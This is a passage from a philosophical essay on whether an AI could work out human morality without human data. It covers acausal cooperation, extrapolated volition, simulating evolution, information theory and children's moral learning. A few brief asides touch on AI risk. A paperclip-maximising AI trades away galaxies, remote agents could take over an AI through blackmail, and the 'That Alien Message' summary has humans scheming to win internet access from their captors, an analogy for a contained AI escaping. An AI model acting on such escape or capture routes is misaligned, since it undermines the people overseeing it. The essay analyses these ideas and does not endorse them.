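where U₁ is its main goal, U₂ is the share of alien AIs that make a cookie, and γ is the weight on cookies. Suppose the main goal has gone wrong and the AI wants paperclips, which it can make out of 10¹¹ galaxies. With γ = 0.1, raising U₂ from 0 to 0.01 multiplies its score by 1.001, so it should be willing to give up about 10⁸ galaxies in return. (Bostrom's own figure is 10⁹, which seems to be a slip.) If the aliens capture 1% of that, 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1% of the influence among that group, humans still get about 100 galaxies.

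This would be a good outcome for humans, but the AI would have learned only what its trading partners want, and nothing about right and wrong. The instructions version comes closer to moral knowledge, though only if most of the aliens consulted know something about morality. Either version requires the AI to know enough physics to estimate which civilisations exist. Bostrom would also like to filter for AIs that are more likely to be friendly to humans, which requires some description of humans. He presents the whole approach as second-best.

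Taking distant agents seriously could also be dangerous. A reply to *an argument against indirect normativity* concedes that a remote agent might take control of an AI through blackmail, but says that many other designs have the same weakness. That may be right, but few designers would choose to make obeying strangers an AI's main goal.

### Norms among agents who never meet

Agents who can't communicate or retaliate might still have reason to cooperate. Oesterheld explains why in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, using a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, once and in private, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 players $2, while defecting gives the defector $5. Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone cooperates, but only $5 if everyone defects. Yet each player gets $5 more by defecting, whatever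 the others do.

The players also know that they think alike. Suppose a player who chooses to cooperate should then think each of the others more likely to cooperate, and let d be the increase in probability. She should expect 38d more dollars from them, but she gives up $5. Cooperating looks better when d is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Many decision theorists reject it because her choice doesn't cause anyone else's, and she would still be $5 richer if she defected.

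Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to a universe large enough to contain many agents who think alike but want different things. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world where little remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. An art lover in a world full of suffering faces the reverse choice. If their decisions are correlated, both do better if each helps the other's cause. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should pursue the same goal, a weighted sum of what each wants.

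Unlike the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this argument doesn't depend on the other side being able to retaliate. It can even give someone a reason to help agents who could never return the favour, because her choice may be correlated with the choices of others who can help her. But the benefit comes only from helping agents who reason in this way, so the argument doesn't directly cover the dog. The dog's pain would count because some distant agents care about animals.

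The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that such agents would agree on general norms rather than strike separate bargains. He also thinks they could do it without simulations. If civilisation A simulates B, which is simulating A, which is simulating B, neither ever finishes. A short proof avoids the regress. Let x mean "both respect the norm", and let □x mean "there is a proof of x". Suppose both civilisations are built so that □(□x → x) implies x. In words, they respect the norm if they can prove that a proof of mutual respect would lead to mutual respect. The rest, a result known as Payor's lemma, takes six lines:

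1. x implies (□x → x), by ordinary logic.
2. So □x implies □(□x → x).
3. □(□x → x) implies x, by assumption.
4. So □x implies x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. Line 4 is a theorem, so □(□x → x).
6. So x, from lines 3 and 5.

This neatly avoids the regress, but the proof works for any x. As with repeated games, the norm could just as easily be tribute to the strong as fair dealing.

In a separate argument about the content of moral norms, Critch expects widespread agreement on respecting boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Living things depend on boundaries to exist, so most of them should want others to ask before crossing. Few would care as much about a rule requiring everyone to follow current fashions. Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this kind of reasoning, though he doubts AIs would automatically discover such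 norms and obey them.

Bostrom (2024) suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* where such norms might come from. The "cosmic host" is whoever has the most influence at the largest scale, and might include advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation or a god. Its members might develop similar values as they mature, or coordinate by predicting each other. Bostrom also raises the possibility that AIs that don't end up with the values their makers intended nearly always go wrong in the same direction.

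Bostrom gives several possible reasons why the host's norms would bear on what is right. The norms might be part of what morality is. People might owe them some deference, as a guest owes some to the rules of a house even if they seem odd. Or, if moral truths are independent of everyone, the host's members might know them better, since humans have no obvious claim to be more reliable than other species. Only the last reason treats the norms as evidence of moral truths that don't depend on them.

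The machine can study mutual prediction with mathematics alone, but to work out what distant agents want, it needs physics and probably natural history. Oesterheld would look for evidence in evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. Much of that research is about humans, the only species known to have reflected at length on its values, so the machine would draw on human records here too.

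### Giving living people more time to think

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* introduces the idea of working out what someone would want if they knew more. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge contains only lemonade, a considerate person brings lemonade. The extrapolation can also assume that the person has considered more arguments and has more self-knowledge and self-control. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long conversation about what revenge does to societies, and someone who campaigns to ban green shoes might discover that she mostly dislikes the people who wear them.

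The machine starts with an accurate model of a real person's mind, computes how these changes would affect it, and ends up with what that person would want. According to the theory, this is what the person was trying to find out by asking what is right. Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* applies the same process to all living humans, and the AI acts on the result to the extent that most of them would agree.

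The changes need limits because, as Arbital points out, a pattern of rotating spirals might change someone's mind without giving them a reason. The theory distinguishes persuasion from tampering by what people would accept as a valid argument. So the machine must draw on human minds for its method as well as its starting values.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to turn a similar idea into a precise goal for an AI. He didn't consider it an adequate solution, but thought it was the first exact goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. The programmers supply brain scans of one person, and the definition picks out a mathematical model that explains the scans. The definition then places this modelled person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and a very long time to reflect. The person's final decision determines what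 the AI should pursue. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. Such a definition is exact even though nobody can carry out the calculation, so the AI has to estimate the answer.

A commenter in the discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* described a problem that arises if the programmers supply only a cryptographic hash of the scans, a short string that identifies the data but can't feasibly be used to recover them. The definition would still pick out the same person, but an AI that had only the definition couldn't even work out that this person would object to torture. Christiano hoped that an AI could learn about the person's likely decisions by watching living people or asking them.

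The hash shows why extrapolated volition can't support the claim that a machine could do without human data. If the method worked, it would show instead that a machine can start from what people believe now and infer what they would believe after reflection.

Even that is uncertain, because reflection may change the person in ways unrelated to finding better reasons. Commenters worried that early decisions about the environment would shape all the later ones, or that the person would give up on the task and live for pleasure. Christiano acknowledged that someone who realised they were hypothetical might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. He later preferred to rely on real people deliberating in safety, partly because hypothetical people in a very strange situation might reach bad conclusions.

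### How many votes does a hive get?

A machine that consults many civilisations has to decide how much each one counts. Nine civilisations of 10 billion people each might believe in individual rights, while one hive civilisation with a trillion members doesn't. Rights would win nine to one if each civilisation had one vote, but the hive would have about 92% of the votes if each individual had one. If votes were proportional to energy use, a single AI that had turned a whole galaxy into paperclip factories might outvote all ten civilisations.

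Bostrom lists these options and others, including extra votes for older civilisations or for those with certain kinds of preferences. Each could produce a different morality from the same simulations. Alien AIs might also make many copies of themselves to gain influence, so his earlier paper suggests counting only AIs that arose independently. That stops AIs from gaining influence by copying themselves, but it gives a tiny civilisation's AI the same weight as a vast one's. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many hives and infinitely many civilisations like ours, neither group has a definite share until someone specifies how to count them.

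Bostrom replies that humans shouldn't simply choose the weighting they like best, because any real cosmic order would already have one. This would make the choice less arbitrary, but the machine would then have to find out how unknown civilisations share influence, which seems harder than finding out whether promises matter. Oesterheld proposes weights that would give everyone who cooperates the same gains from compromise. This is reasonable, but equal gains is only one idea of fairness, and he acknowledges that gains are difficult to compare between very different agents.

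A more modest and seemingly better reply is that the machine could ignore the average and look for values that do well under almost any weighting. Keeping agreements and not attacking others without cause might both pass that test, but the judgment about the stranger in the river probably wouldn't.

### Family, loyalty and purity

Norms for dealings between civilisations might cover trade, invasion and honesty but leave out much of what people feel most strongly about, such as how to treat siblings or bury parents, because civilisations don't have families. Similarly, treaties between countries rarely cover how citizens should treat their grandparents.

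Bostrom allows that good cosmic citizens may have some room to pursue their own preferences. That would make loyalty to family permissible, but a machine that learned only this couldn't predict that humans value it. Critch's idea about boundaries goes further, because it applies to a person's skin as well as to a planet. It fits the river case fairly well, since pushing a stranger into the water crosses a boundary without his consent and failing to throw a rope doesn't. But Haidt's siblings both consented, so it gives no reason to condemn them.

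Distant agents might also care about what happens inside other civilisations, like the opponents of suffering Oesterheld describes. A norm against cruelty could then protect the dog. Agents in another galaxy have a less obvious reason to care whether a man eats his dead dog or a son reports his father.

The objection is much weaker against rerunning evolution, because the simulated species would have their own relatives, rivals and diseases. It does not apply to extrapolated volition, which starts with people who already have these feelings, although they might lose some of them on reflection.

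### Suffering inside the simulation

A faithful simulation of evolution would contain hunger, predators and disease, because these pressures help shape the values it is supposed to reveal. If the simulated animals can feel, a machine using the simulation to find out whether a dog's pain matters might cause more pain than all the dogs in history have felt. It would also have to run the simulation many times to find out which values recur.

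Simulating a person's reflection raises a similar worry on a smaller scale. One commenter on Christiano's proposal compared it to kidnapping someone and shutting them in a box for life to answer a moral question. Such a person might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably start by creating a very pleasant place to work, with a community. That answers much of the worry about loneliness, but it wouldn't help with simulated evolution, because selection requires some creatures to do worse than others.

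A more general reply is that the machine can reason about minds without running them. An astronomer can predict an eclipse without building a moon, and Critch's civilisations need only short proofs about one another. This kind of reasoning works best for broad conclusions, for example that most social species will punish cheats. Finer judgments may require a more detailed model, and nobody knows how detailed a model of a mind can become before it has experiences of its own. Another commenter on Christiano's proposal accepted that in principle an AI needn't run the program, but thought it might have to in practice.

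People also disagree about whether simulated minds matter. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that members of the same small online community hold opposite views. Someone who thinks such minds matter could welcome a future of endless virtual happiness, which someone who doesn't would see as humanity replaced by worthless computers. A machine couldn't safely leave this disagreement for its simulated people to resolve, because it would need an answer before simulating them.

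## Whether computation can replace evolutionary experience

A machine that simulates other minds, or reasons about them without simulating them, uses computation in place of experience. According to a strong version of the contingency view, this can't work, because moral intuitions are facts that human ancestors learned by living and dying over millions of years, and no computer can get to them any faster.

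The claim that nothing can replace evolution could mean that moral intuitions contain information a machine has to observe, because it doesn't follow from anything the machine already knows. A stranger's phone number is like this, since nobody can work it out by reasoning alone. The claim could also mean that moral intuitions are the result of a long process, and that the only way to learn the result is to run the process. Similarly, someone who has two chess programs has all the information that determines who would win a long game between them, but may still have to run the game to find out. People who make the claim often mean both, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

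### What a program can't add

The algorithmic information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros contains very little, while a record of a million coin tosses nearly always contains about a million bits.

Write K(x) for the algorithmic information in x, and suppose that a program p turns x into y. Anyone can then describe y by giving the shortest program for x, followed by p. So

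K(y) ≤ K(x) + length of p + a small constant

If a program p is 1,000 bits long and starts with no other data, its output when it halts contains little more than 1,000 bits of information, even if it ran for a trillion years. Someone who stops it early can add a little information by choosing when to stop, but choosing among the first trillion steps adds at most about 40 bits. So if human morality contains a million bits that the machine in the sealed room doesn't have, the machine can't get them by thinking longer.

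It seems that a machine could get human morality without learning it from experience, by writing a short program that runs every possible history, on every planet, under every simple set of physical laws. Human history would be among them, including the dog-sitter and Haidt's siblings.

A machine that has run every history must still pick out the human one before it can report what humans think, and that takes additional bits. Similarly, a program of a few lines can print every possible 500-page book. One of the books describes human morality perfectly, and another gives the same description with "right" and "wrong" exchanged. Finding the correct one requires its shelf number, and since there are as many shelf numbers as books, a typical shelf number is as long as a book. The program can be short because it prints every book without choosing between them, but most of the individual books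 have no short description.

### Twenty questions

How many bits it takes depends on what the machine has to pick out. Selecting one item from N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, because each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities. Suppose the machine has simulated a very large number of intelligent social species, and one in a million has a morality like ours. Since

log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9

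about 20 bits select that group. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 20 bits is about four words.

The number of bits needed to select the group grows slowly as the group gets rarer. If one species in a trillion has a morality like ours, selecting the group takes 40 bits. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. If humanlike morality were that rare among the simulated species, selecting the group would take about 3,322 bits, roughly the information in two pages of English.

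Specifying the exact course of human history takes far more information. A child inherits one chromosome from each of a parent's 23 pairs, so recording which ones came from both parents takes 46 bits, even ignoring the pieces that chromosomes exchange. For the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived, that alone comes to 4.6 trillion bits. Hardly any of this information affects what people think about promises. If one person in the Middle Ages had inherited their mother's other chromosome 9, people today would almost certainly still think it wrong to abandon a friend's dog.

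The contingency and cooperation views partly differ on how many of these bits matter. If nearly all social species condemn promise-breaking, the machine needs almost no information to predict that humans do. Predicting finer judgments takes more, because the species in the selected group have moralities similar but not identical to ours.

Twenty bits is also the best case. A yes-or-no question whose answer the machine already assigned 90% probability yields only 0.47 bits on average, so it would take more than forty such questions to get twenty bits. The answers must also bear on morality, though they needn't be moral facts. If species that raise a few slow-growing young nearly always have strong duties to children, then the number of children its builders have would give the machine evidence about their ethics.

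Natural history is therefore very valuable. The genome of one mouse contains enough information to pick out Earth from as many simulated planets as a computer could hold. Together with fossils and ape genomes, it would give the machine a good idea of what human ancestors were like until they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees, but the machine would still lack most of the information about what happened after that.

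### The size of a genome

The human genome puts a crude ceiling on how much evolution can have written into people's genes. It has about 3.1 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters and so takes 2 bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. That is slightly more than a compact disc holds. (Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which tries to predict when AI might transform the economy, uses 750 megabytes.)

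The share that bears on morality must be far smaller. Much of the genome consists of repeated sequences and stretches with no known function, and the rest also has to build livers and kneecaps. Mice have about as many bases as humans, so the length says little about how sophisticated the animal is. A machine with natural history would also have most of the human genome already, from other apes. Humans and chimpanzees differ at roughly 35 million single letters. A list of those differences would take about 40 megabytes, and about half of the changes happened on the chimpanzee side. Most of the others probably do nothing. (Longer insertions and deletions add something to this.)

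Nobody knows how much of the remainder affects moral feelings. Cotra left open even the easier question of what fraction of the genome matters for brain development.

The ceiling also applies only to genetic information. Confucian writers filled many books with the duties of sons, and none of that is in DNA. A genome is also not much use without a cell to read it. A machine with the full human genome and a perfect knowledge of chemistry would arguably have all the inherited information about morality, but it would still need time to work out how the genome builds a brain and what that brain does before it knew a single moral judgment.

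### Objects that take a long time to make

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth. The depth of x is the smallest number of steps a program needs to produce x, counting only programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one that produces it. The definition allows these few extra bits because the shortest program might be very slow when a slightly longer one would finish quickly.

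A string of zeros is shallow. A record of coin tosses contains a lot of information, but it is also shallow because a program can store the record and print it. A table of the best move in every chess position is probably deep. A short program could compute it from the rules by searching every line of play, but the search would take longer than the universe has existed.

Bennett showed that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. If moral intuitions are deep, a machine that starts with mathematics alone can't reach them quickly, however clever it is. This is probably the best argument for the claim about time, but a long history doesn't show that the result is deep. If someone tossed a coin once a year for four billion years, a program could print the record in moments. Depth depends on the fastest way to make something from a short description, which may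 not be how nature made it. A few lines of algebra are enough to calculate when cooperation is beneficial, even though natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce animals that return favours.

Deep objects can also be copied. Computing the chess table would take a very long time, but copying part of it from someone else's disk would take a few minutes. Living things are good candidates for deep objects, and a machine with genomes and field notes has copies of some of them. It isn't starting from something shallow, so Bennett's result doesn't prevent it from reaching human morality quickly. The result applies fully only to a machine that starts with mathematics or simple physical laws.

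### Skipping ahead

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than running it step by step. A well-known candidate is his Rule 30, which fills in rows of black and white cells, one below another. The color of each new cell depends on the cells to its upper left, directly above it and to its upper right. The new cell is black if the upper-left cell is black or at least one of the other two is, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column soon looks random. Nobody has found a way to get the column's billionth cell without working through the rows, or proved that no such way exists. A very similar rule makes a cell black when exactly one of the upper-left and upper-right cells is black. This produces nested triangles, and anyone can work out the billionth row without computing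 the rows before it.

If evolution is irreducible in every detail, like Rule 30, a machine can't skip any of its steps. But a human generation takes about 25 years because bodies need time to grow, and a fast enough computer could simulate the same steps in much less time.

Evolution probably isn't irreducible in every respect that matters. Nobody can follow every molecule in a kettle, but people know that it will boil in a few minutes. Biologists can also predict some results of evolution without rerunning it. In certain wasps, one or more mothers lay their eggs in a fig, and the sons mate with the females that hatch there. A mother who has the fig to herself gains nothing from extra sons, who would only compete with their brothers. In 1967 Hamilton calculated that with n mothers, the best proportion of sons is (n − 1)/(2n), which is a quarter for two mothers, two-fifths for five, and close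 to half for many. Later researchers found that wasps do have a higher proportion of sons when more mothers share a fig.

Another prediction comes closer to morality. In the 1970s the biologist Richard Alexander knew of no mammal that lived as termites do, with a breeding queen and workers, but he told audiences what one would be like. He said it would live in safe burrows, probably in hard tropical soil, and eat large underground roots. A listener told him that this sounded like the naked mole-rat. In 1981 Jennifer Jarvis, who had been studying mole-rats, reported that a naked mole-rat colony has a single breeding female and that the others work, which matched the main features of the society Alexander had described.

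These predictions worked because selection was strong and the animals had few good options. Shulman and Bostrom look for the same pattern in traits that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet both lines developed good memories and tool use. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such traits did not evolve entirely independently, because these animals inherited some of the same biological components. All animal eyes, for example, use proteins that a common ancestor already had.

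Traits that evolved only once are much harder to learn from. Any species that wonders how hard it is to evolve intelligence will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even if intelligence almost never evolves. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from such evidence, and one of the main approaches strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily. Likewise, people who argue about where their morality came from must have one, so its existence on Earth is poor evidence of how often it would appear in a simulation. The figure of one species in a million is only an assumption. Nobody has predicted anything as specific as the condemnation of the siblings in Haidt's story from evolutionary theory alone.

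### The cost of a rerun

Where theory can't predict the result, the machine might have to run the process. Cotra estimated how much computing the nervous systems of all animals have done since the first neurons, about 600 million years or 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Most of it happened in very small animals. She assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, each doing 10,000 operations a second, her estimate for a nematode worm. That makes 10²⁵ operations a second, and 10⁴¹ in total.

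Cotra used this figure as a high estimate of the computing needed to develop a transformative AI. She thought there was only about a 10% chance that it would take more, because engineers could use smaller populations and clearer tests than nature did. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review, Ahuja and Schmidt instead estimated how much computing the solar energy that has reached the Earth could have powered at the efficiency of a brain or a body. Their upper bounds were 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, a little below Cotra's figure.

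None of these figures includes the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt list critics' estimates of 10⁴⁵ operations to simulate the whole Earth and 10⁶⁰ to simulate it molecule by molecule. Selection effects could multiply the computation needed by up to a million, because a simulator might need many attempts to reproduce what happened once on Earth.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012. They counted about 10²⁵ neurons alive at a time, mostly in insects, and estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the neurons are. (Their inputs seem to give 10³⁴ at the low end, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations in total, which is close to Cotra's figure.) They thought engineers could reduce this by perhaps 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, because evolution wasn't aimed at intelligence.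 Much of the selection was for other traits, such as immune defences against constantly evolving parasites.

Simplifications like these are riskier when the goal is to reconstruct moral intuitions. Disgust at corpses may well have evolved because of the danger of disease, so a simulation that left out parasites could also lose some moral intuitions. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest replacing the ancestral environment with artificial tests of reasoning. That might produce an excellent problem-solver, but there is no reason to expect it to develop moral intuitions such as concern for siblings.

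A machine that knew natural history could save much more computation by starting the simulation later. Suppose it simulated only the seven million years or so since the human line split from that of chimpanzees, with a million individuals alive at a time and 10¹⁵ operations per second for each brain. It would need about 2 × 10³⁵ operations, again not counting those needed to simulate the surroundings.

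This is within the range of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations that Bostrom (2003) gives in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* for simulating the entire mental history of humankind. The 2001 draft of the paper lists the factors: 100 billion people, 50 years each, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second per brain. (With the right number of seconds in a year, they give about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷, which doesn't affect his argument.) Bostrom's figure is so much lower than Cotra's partly because it leaves out all other animals. He also assumes that the simulator already knows how to build human brains, moral intuitions included, so his figure covers the computation needed to replay human thought but not to discover what humans are like.

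For comparison, the largest AI training run of known size is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Companies rarely publish these numbers, and Epoch AI marks some of its estimates for other models as speculative.

| Calculation | Operations | Multiple of the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 training run (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Human mental history (Bostrom) | 10³³ to 10³⁶ | 2 million to 2 billion |
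| Brains in the human line since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10³⁵ | 400 million |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion |
| One million reruns of all nervous systems | 10⁴⁷ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a run would reach 10⁴¹ operations about 20 years after Grok 4, but much of the growth comes from higher spending, which can't keep rising at that rate. The physical limits are much further off. Bostrom cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could do 10⁴² operations a second. Such a computer could rerun the history of nervous systems in a tenth of a second, or a million times in a little over a day.

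The rarer humanlike morality is among the simulation runs, the more information and computation the machine needs, but the computation grows far faster. If humanlike morality appears in one run out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of one in a million, the machine needs two pages of information instead of four words. But the expected number of runs needed to find it grows by a factor of 10⁹⁹⁴, and no physically possible computer could run that many.

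Observation can greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose human morality depended on ten unlikely events in a row, each with a chance of one in a hundred. Without any records to check against, a machine would need about 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, complete runs to get all ten. If it could check each event against fossils or other records, it could continue from the run that matched, and would need only about 100 attempts at each stage, or 1,000 partial runs altogether.

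Engineers have reproduced some products of evolution without rerunning it. Cotra noted that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took less computation to train than she estimated for one second of evolution, yet it could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her report with a lot of foresight but concludes that its main forecast, which centred on the 2050s, is no longer plausible. Most current forecasts give earlier dates. These successes are weaker evidence about morality, because AlphaStar first learned from human games and language models learn from human writing, so both could copy the results of a long evolutionary process.

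### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, written earlier in the same year as his exchange with Dai, is about how much a good reasoner can learn from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker at a rate of one bit a second. They stop after six or seven weeks, having sent 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. People notice that the signal nearly repeats itself at regular intervals, which suggests a grid. Physicists eventually guess that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later and shows how the objects have moved. By the fifth grid, they can roughly predict what each new one will look like.

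Much later, the pictures show aliens with tentacles trying to teach the humans a word for "rock". The humans' evolutionary psychologists work out how the aliens might have evolved and how to persuade them to grant internet access. This takes the humans half a billion years, but the aliens think so slowly that only three days pass for them.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. Each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but that limit allows far more learning than people assume. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not yet as its leading hypothesis.

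The story is fiction, so it doesn't show that any of this would work. Physics is also an unusually favourable subject because its basic laws are simple and apply everywhere, so an apple in an orchard gives evidence about the planets. But a historical accident may leave no trace in most places, and Yudkowsky himself points out that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The machine won't learn from an apple whether a particular village thinks it shameful to marry a cousin, however many frames it sees.

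The humans in the story also begin working out the aliens' psychology once they can see the aliens and what they do with their tentacles, rather than deriving it from physics. In the sealed room, the equivalent would be having records of humans, which fits the position Yudkowsky took with Dai a few months later. The story mainly suggests that a machine wouldn't have to look at those records for long.

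The claim about information therefore holds, but in a weaker form than people who talk about millions of years of experience probably mean. If part of human morality could have turned out differently, a machine needs evidence to learn that part, however much it computes. It might not need much evidence, and some could come from bones or other apes. The claim about time is not true in general, because a computer can take evolution's steps faster, theory can skip some of them, and copies of the results already exist. It could still hold for a judgment that depends on a long chain of accidents and that nobody recorded, since a machine might have no practical way to find it. By contrast, a machine could learn the judgment about Haidt's siblings by asking a few people, even though it could spend 10³⁵ operations on simulated apes and still get that judgment wrong.

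## What people inherit and what they learn in a lifetime

Within a few years of birth, children object to cheating, resent broken promises and worry about hurt animals. They develop these intuitions without simulating human evolution, drawing only on the people around them and a genome that holds about as much data as a compact disc. How much each contributes matters for machines. If children learn most of their moral intuitions from modest evidence, with the same abilities they use to learn about cups and staircases, then a machine that is good at learning could do the same without the experience accumulated over evolution.

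Moral nativists think children inherit a good deal of specifically moral knowledge, while moral empiricists think children need only general learning abilities to acquire morality. Both accept that genes and experience contribute.

### A grammar of right and wrong

In the best-known nativist argument, Noam Chomsky argued that children end up knowing more grammar than the sentences they hear could teach them, so they must be born with some of it. John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, makes a similar argument about morality in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). Children of three or four already judge a deliberate act differently from an accident with the same result, and Mikhail doubts that anyone taught them to.

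He thinks that people who hear about the runaway trolley unconsciously turn the story into a kind of diagram and then apply rules to it. The diagram shows what the person did, what that caused, and which effects were means to the goal rather than side effects. One rule forbids deliberately using harmful force on someone. Another, the principle of double effect, permits an act with a bad side effect if the good outweighs the bad and there is no better way to achieve the good. Pushing the large man off the footbridge uses harmful force on him as a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the worker on the side track dies as a side effect of diverting the trolley.

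Mikhail, Marc Hauser and others tested this in a large online study in 2007, using two stories in which someone can turn the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the five workers. In one story, a heavy man on the loop would stop the trolley. In the other, a heavy object would stop it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. In the first story, 56% of people thought it permissible to turn the trolley, compared with 72% in the second. Few of those who judged the stories differently could explain why.

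Mikhail argues that children must inherit the rule, because adults who can't state it can hardly teach it. But people can teach a rule they can't state by giving enough examples of it. Children pick up their parents' accents, for instance, though few parents could describe the rules of their own accent. The argument therefore depends on how many examples children get and how much they can learn from each one.

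Railton (2017) takes another objection from Hume in *Moral Learning*. Before a child can apply an inborn rule against harming people, she has to pick out harms, intentions and accidents from what she sees, and nobody teaches her to do that either. Railton argues that general learning must already be powerful enough to do this, which may leave less for the inborn rule to explain.

### Three scoldings

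The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues tried to show that the evidence children get is richer than it looks. They used the statistical result that a narrow hypothesis gains support over a broader one when every example fits it, because if the broader one were true, some examples would probably fall outside the narrow one.

Suppose a child is trying to work out a nursery rule about sand, paint, water and beads. A narrow rule would forbid tipping any of these onto the floor, which makes four kinds of violation. A broad rule would also forbid leaving any of them there after someone else has tipped them out, which makes eight. The child sees the teacher scold three children, each for tipping something out.

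If the narrow rule is right and each kind of violation is equally likely, the chance of seeing those particular three scoldings is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. If the broad rule is right, it is (1/8)³, or 1 in 512. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by

(8/4)³ = 8 to 1

Even if the child first thought the broad rule three times as likely as the narrow one, she should now favour the narrow rule by 8 to 3, a probability of about 73%. She can also change her mind quickly, because if the teacher scolds someone for walking away from another child's spilled paint, the narrow rule can't be right.

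The nursery rules differ in the same way that pushing a stranger into a river differs from failing to throw him a rope. Nichols and his colleagues looked at recordings of adults talking to small children and found that the adults nearly always corrected things the child had done, and hardly ever things the child had let happen. A child who reasoned as described above would conclude that most rules are about doing. She wouldn't need to be told, or to inherit, the idea that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

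The calculation assumes that teachers scold every kind of violation equally often. They may not, because a child who tips out paint is easier to notice than one who walks past a spill. Suppose the broad rule is right, but teachers scold children for leaving a mess only a quarter as often as for making one. Then the chance that a given scolding is for tipping out paint is 1 in 5 rather than 1 in 8, and three such scoldings favour the narrow rule by only (5/4)³, or slightly less than 2 to 1. So the child's conclusion depends partly on what she thinks teachers notice.

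Adults in these experiments also seemed to prefer narrow rules before they had much evidence. After a single example of someone deliberately causing a bad result, they tended to conclude that a made-up rule prohibited only causing it, not allowing it. Ayars and Nichols (2017) found that experience can change this bias. People who had just learned three made-up rules against allowing something were more likely to expect the next rule to be of that kind. The bias could be inborn or could itself come from experience, but an experiment on adults, who have been corrected for breaking rules for decades, can't show which.

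If Nichols is right, a machine could learn from very little data to distinguish pushing someone from not rescuing them, but the data would come from adults who already draw that distinction. A child can learn from three scoldings which rule her nursery has, but not why nurseries have rules like that. The empiricist argument therefore counts against the claim that moral learning takes millions of years of experience, but it doesn't show that a machine could learn the distinction without ever seeing a human being scold anyone.

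### Learning by imagining

Railton's account depends less on teachers. He begins with rats. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, activity in its brain retraces routes through the maze, including shortcuts it has never taken. The rat has built a map that doesn't depend on where it is standing, and it can try out possible actions on the map.

Railton thinks that a baby builds a similar model of people, which covers what is good or bad for them as well as what they do for her. She should notice when an adult plays favourites, even if she is the favourite today, because favourites change. An older child can use causal simulation to work out that a dog left alone for a week will run out of food, and empathic simulation to get some sense of what that would be like for the dog. The moral verdict comes to mind without visible reasoning, much as a fluent speaker hears that a sentence is odd without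 being able to say which rule it breaks.

Children who disagree with their families about eating meat provide some evidence for this account. From about the age of six, a few refuse to eat it although everyone else at home does. They mention animal suffering more often than children raised in vegetarian families do. Their refusal is hard to explain if children simply absorb the norms around them. The mathematics of cooperation doesn't easily explain it either, because animals can't reciprocate. The children may have heard the idea from someone outside the family, but most children who hear it keep eating meat.

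The account also explains some moral failures. A child can learn only from the people and situations she meets, and those are rarely a fair sample. Railton points out that prejudice often favours high-status groups rather than the child's own, and that children from a despised group often come to share the low opinion of it. If people were born preferring their own group, we would expect the opposite. A machine that learned this way would presumably pick up the same prejudices from the same unfair sample.

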